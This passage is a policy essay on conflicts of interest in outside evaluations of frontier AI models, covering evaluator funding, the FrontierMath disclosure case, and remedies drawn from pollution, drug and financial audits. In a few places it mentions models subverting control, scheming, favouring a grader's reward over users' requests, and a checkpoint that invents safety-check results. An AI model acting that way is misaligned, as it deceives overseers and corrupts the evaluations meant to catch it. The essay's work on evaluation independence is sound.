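METR, Apollo and the government institutes could easily start by each publishing a yearly total of engagements and reports, without naming any company, if their contracts allowed it. Laws could provide some of the remaining information. Illinois's SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. If the public knew how many audits were required, it could compare that total with the number of reports published.

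Self-censorship would be the hardest thing to record, because it happens before there is any text to redact. Evaluators could deposit their first full draft with a neutral body before the developer sees it, and that body could compare it with the published version after a year or two. METR did something close to this in public when it released both versions of its review in May. But an evaluator worried about being invited back may soften the first draft too, and only people who have worked on such reports could say how often that happens. A confidential survey of current and former evaluators would be imperfect evidence, but it could uncover findings that were never written down.

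## Conflicts of interest in who pays and who chooses the evaluator

An evaluator may soften the first draft of its report because the developer pays it, because it wants to test the next model or does other business with the developer, or because its staff have friends, shares or job prospects there. Even without lying, an evaluator that fears losing the developer as a client may run fewer of the tests most likely to embarrass it. The developer also usually chooses its evaluators, so it can stop inviting those whose work it dislikes without giving a reason.

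### Money, access, business and personal ties

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, saying that the field needs stable funding. It promises that no payment depends on the results, which rules out a bonus for a favorable report. But an assessor that depends on these fees still needs the next contract, and OpenAI decides who gets it.

METR and Transluce take no cash from OpenAI, but both get free computing or model access from it. For Transluce's December pilot, OpenAI also supplies devices and temporary workspace.

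This free support matters more when an evaluator can use it for other research. Such access is closer to a gift, because the evaluator would otherwise have to buy it. The computing that Transluce uses to test OpenAI's models is a cost of the test, so Transluce doesn't profit from it. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that several developers gave METR ongoing access for other research even when it wasn't running an evaluation, and she listed this among METR's conflicting incentives.

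Dependence on future access affects unpaid evaluators too. METR took no fee for its four-company study in early 2026, yet it admitted that its need for good working relationships had influenced the study's design. METR can get access to OpenAI's unreleased models only from OpenAI, which can replace METR with another evaluator.

An evaluator's other business with a developer can be worth more than the evaluation. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses the case to argue that an auditor that fears losing a valuable client will ignore signs of fraud. Accenture, which Anthropic has hired as an embedded evaluator, is in a similar position. In December 2025 the two companies set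 up a joint business group to sell AI services to large firms, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A damaging report on Anthropic could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

Goodfire's position at OpenAI is unusual because OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz relays. The report says Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's founders don't simply want OpenAI's money. But OpenAI could bid again, so Goodfire's owners have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, also invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. An investor's interests could make an evaluator too harsh as well as too kind.

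Goodfire will do the work with its own software platform, so a successful project would also advertise its product. This conflict of interest matters less than it would for METR or Apollo, because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who have good reason to want them accurate. It would matter a great deal if OpenAI later cited Goodfire's work to the public as an independent check.

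Apollo Research has a different kind of tie to OpenAI because the two have repeatedly done joint research, including stress tests of the training that OpenAI designed to prevent scheming. Apollo must now judge whether OpenAI's training rewards models for subverting control. If that training includes methods Apollo helped develop or approved earlier, Apollo will be partly checking its own work. Yet the joint research has also produced results that were probably unwelcome to OpenAI. One project found that as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favor what a task's grader would reward over what users or OpenAI's leaders had asked for.

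Personal ties are hard to avoid in a field this small. Barnes worked at OpenAI before she started METR, and she writes that METR needs to hire people who might otherwise work for the developers, where pay is rising steeply. Such people make good evaluators because they understand how models are trained, but they may also have friends at the developers and shares that they can't sell for some time. Koivula and Tlaie point to another risk, that assessors later take jobs at companies they have assessed. Suppose an evaluator's team leader still holds $2 million of a developer's shares. A report that lowered the company's value by 5% would cost that person $100,000, even if the evaluator had refused every payment from the developer.

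### FrontierMath and the late disclosure

A developer's money can damage trust even when nobody has falsified a result, as the FrontierMath benchmark shows. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, released this set of several hundred original mathematics problems in November 2024. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days, and the leading models at the time solved under 2% of the set.

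On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's math benchmark. The same day, Epoch added a note to its paper saying that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about this support. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch was holding back to check scores independently. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material.

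In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said that its contract with OpenAI had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch. He called this a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 that April, it scored about 10%. The gap between this score and OpenAI's own doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model was different, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems.

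The secrecy did more harm than the funding itself. If Epoch had disclosed the arrangement in November, mathematicians could have decided whether to contribute, and readers could have asked about the held-back problems before they saw the score. In *Our funding*, Epoch AI promises to inform the public about AI without pushing a policy agenda. An organization can keep that promise without telling readers who paid for a benchmark.

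A developer usually wants a high score on a test of ability, such as FrontierMath, and a low score on a test for deception. In both cases, the company funding the test may learn the questions in advance, so the funding terms need to cover who can see the test as well as who pays for it.

### What happened when pollution auditors stopped working for polluters

The best evidence that an auditor's incentives change its findings comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution, but each factory chose and paid its auditor.

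The researchers randomly put about half of the experiment's 473 factories under a new system. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to measure pollution again at a random sample of the audited factories. In the second year they also tied the auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

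Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

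Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, in which the factory no longer chose and paid them. Their honesty therefore depended on their incentives as well as their character. Even if evaluators are conscientious, as their defenders often say, who chooses and pays them can still affect what they report.

The researchers changed several things together, so the trial can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone, or central payment without repeat checks. Each part also suits AI testing differently:

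| Part of the reform | Pollution audits in Gujarat | Tests of unreleased AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Many firms could take the same standard measurements | Only a few organizations can test for scheming or biological risks |
| Central payment | The fund replaced the factory as the auditor's paymaster | A fund could do the same, but the developer would still control access |
| Repeat checks | Pollution could change between the two visits | A second team can test exactly the same checkpoint, if the developer allows it |
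| Pay for accuracy | The repeat measurement gave a standard to compare with | Works for failure rates, but poorly for judgments about overall risk |

Gujarat's auditors often charged too little to cover proper measurements, and nothing suggests that AI evaluators invent data as often as they did. METR and Apollo also publish under their own names, so a false report would damage their reputations, while few people outside the regulator would have read a factory's audit. The 80% figure therefore can't be used as a forecast for AI. The trial supports the more modest conclusion that an evaluator will probably report more bad news if its next job doesn't depend on the company it is testing.

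### How drug companies get better results

Medicine has a larger body of evidence, though none of it is as clean as the Gujarat trial. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also agreed with their results less often.

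The sponsored studies were at least as rigorous as the others by the usual measures, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment. Their more favorable results probably had other causes, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one or leaving a disappointing study unpublished. Some of the difference could also be innocent, since companies may sponsor trials mainly of products that already look promising. The review can't rule that out because nobody assigned the sponsors at random.

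This finding applies quite well to AI, because a developer also helps decide what question an evaluator asks. OpenAI agreed on seven questions with the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and nearly all of them concerned the agents rather than the company. An evaluator can do flawless work within such limits and still give the public too favorable a view of the developer. A reader who checks only the quality of the method will miss this problem, as a reader of a well-run drug trial might.

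Drug research has one advantage over AI testing. Researchers normally have to register a trial before it starts, so outsiders can at least see that a study existed and ask what happened to the results.

### Telling readers, or turning the money down

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and the FrontierMath case shows why it has to come early. An evaluator can state in each report who paid, what free support it received, what other business it does with the developer, and whether any author owns shares in the developer. METR promises to reduce its conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. Transluce also has a public policy on independence and transparency.

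Readers who learn of an evaluator's conflict of interest may not know how much to discount its report. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the guessers didn't correct for it enough. The experiment is weak evidence about professional evaluators, who have reputations to protect, but it is a reason to treat disclosure as a minimum and to remove conflicts where possible.

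An evaluator can also refuse the developer's money, which removes the fear of losing a fee but means somebody else has to pay. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as evaluators do in larger, more established industries. If only organizations with rich donors could afford to test models, developers would have fewer evaluators to choose from and the public would hear fewer opinions.

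FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, says that free work subsidizes wealthy companies. Its *We are committed to transparency* describes a compromise in which FAR.AI charges developers market rates where practical, but limits their combined payments to 10% of its yearly revenue and discloses the share. Because of this cap, it could afford to lose any one developer as a client. It has also turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish.

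This cap deals with money and does little about confidentiality. FAR.AI acknowledges that non-disclosure agreements often stop it from discussing its tests of unreleased models, but it promises never to sign one that would limit what it can say about publicly available models. A paid evaluator that may publish would be more useful to readers than an unpaid one that must stay silent, so the fee alone is a poor guide to independence.

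An evaluator's donors can have conflicts of interest too. METR's supporters include foundations and the UK AI Security Institute, which tests many of the same models. They also include individuals at Jane Street, a trading firm that bought Anthropic shares in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommends grants to METR. Much of that fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. None of this shows that a donor has tried to influence METR, and its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were fairly critical.

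Philanthropic funding can create the opposite bias, toward finding danger. Many donors fund AI safety work because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic, and METR's stated mission is to help the world avoid "catastrophic mistakes". An evaluator that kept finding little danger might have trouble raising money from them. A skeptic of AI risk could reasonably want some tests done by evaluators with other funders. But donors are numerous and can't refuse METR access to a model, so any one of them has less power over METR than a developer has.

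METR has tightened its rules on donations. Barnes earlier wrote that METR was open to gifts from developers' employees who weren't senior decision-makers, provided such gifts made up less than half its funding. METR now accepts no donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This removes an obvious problem, because donors who supply nearly half of a nonprofit's budget can influence what it does. As METR summarizes it, the rule mentions employees but not investors, who can have just as much money at stake.

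### Pooled funds and neutral assignment

Developers could pay for evaluations without hiring the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund, to which each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company when they wrote. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set the qualifications for assessors, and select and pay them. Industry and civil society would advise it, and the Frontier Model Forum would bring in the first members and money.

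With a percentage instead of a fee for each test, the fund grows as developers spend more, and no company saves money by inviting fewer evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie would also give assessors a protected way to report interference and would penalize companies that retaliate. The plan draws on TÜV, the German inspection bodies. More than 20 entrepreneurs founded TÜV's forerunner after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865.

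The fund would still take most of its money from the companies it tests. If one of them contributed a quarter of the budget and threatened to leave after a harsh report, the managers might hesitate to send the same assessor again. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* describes a partial safeguard. The nonprofit accepts corporate money only as general support, not for particular programs. A company therefore can't choose which projects its money supports, but it can still withdraw all of it. Companies would find it much harder to threaten withdrawal if the law required their contributions or if they had committed to them several years ahead.

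Having a neutral body assign evaluators also takes away the developer's choice. The body could keep a list of qualified organizations for each kind of risk and draw one at random. Suppose four can test for scheming. A developer choosing among them might give no work to the one that wrote the harshest report last year, but a random draw would give that organization a one in four chance whatever it wrote. The developer could object to the organization drawn by giving a reason, such as a security lapse or a tie to a competitor, and the neutral body would decide.

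By contrast, OpenAI both chose its four evaluators and approves Transluce's individual staff, whom it can screen for conflicts of interest. It has good reason to look for ties to rivals, who would want to see its internal models, but much less reason to object to someone who owns OpenAI shares or hopes for a job there. Someone other than OpenAI should check for ties to OpenAI itself.

Random assignment works badly if only one organization has the necessary skill, and a fixed list of evaluators could keep new ones out. The greater obstacle is that a developer can refuse the evaluator a neutral body assigns. Gujarat's factories had to accept an auditor because the state required one. Without a similar law or a binding promise, a developer could agree to random assignment and then give an unwelcome evaluator only two days with the model.

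### Cooling-off periods and second opinions

A cooling-off period makes someone wait before moving between an evaluator and a developer. American law has had a similar rule for financial audits since 2002. An accounting firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for the firm within the past year. The wait makes it harder for auditors to win an immediate job by pleasing a client.

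OpenAI's November 2026 protocols for embedded assessments include a section on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A cool-off period can bar evaluators from joining a rival developer, which protects OpenAI's secrets, or from joining OpenAI itself, which protects the public's confidence in the report. A developer will care more about the first restriction. Evaluators should insist on the second as well, and it should last long enough that nobody writes a report while expecting a job offer from OpenAI.

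Making former employees wait two years before they evaluate their old company would shrink the pool of evaluators. Someone who leaves a developer's safety team may be one of a few dozen people who understand its monitoring system, and much of that knowledge would be out of date after two years because the system would have changed. An evaluation organization could instead let a recent employee explain the system but not write or approve conclusions about it. Owning shares in the developer would still be a conflict after the wait, so former employees would also need to sell theirs before working on its assessments.

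Koivula and Tlaie would also require assessors to stop assessing a company after a set period, as British rules require for the auditors of listed companies. Rotation would limit the comfortable relationships that grow over repeated projects, but it would also lose experience that took months to gain, and there may be nobody equally qualified to take over. A developer could bring in a second organization to work alongside the first before the first leaves.

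The Gujarat reform included repeat checks by a second evaluator. An auditor who expects someone to measure again has more to lose from a false reading. In the earlier example of the checkpoint that invents the results of safety checks, the first evaluator might see this behavior in 2 of 100 trials. If a second evaluator using the same settings saw it in 5, chance could easily explain the difference. If the second saw it in 15, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and someone would need to compare the transcripts. The two might have scored ambiguous answers differently, or the first might have been too generous.

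A neutral body should pick which results the second team repeats, and only after the first evaluator has finished, so that neither the developer nor the first evaluator knows in advance which results will be checked. The developer would have to keep the checkpoint and give the second team the same access as the first. Storing a checkpoint costs little compared with training a model, and the second team needs to repeat only a sample of the results.

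The two evaluators also shouldn't depend on the same company for most of their income. Repeating the first evaluator's tests can catch errors in them, but it would miss anything the first agreement excluded, such as the developer's own safeguards. The second evaluator would therefore also need permission to question the scope, which a developer is likely to resist more than a request to run the same test twice.
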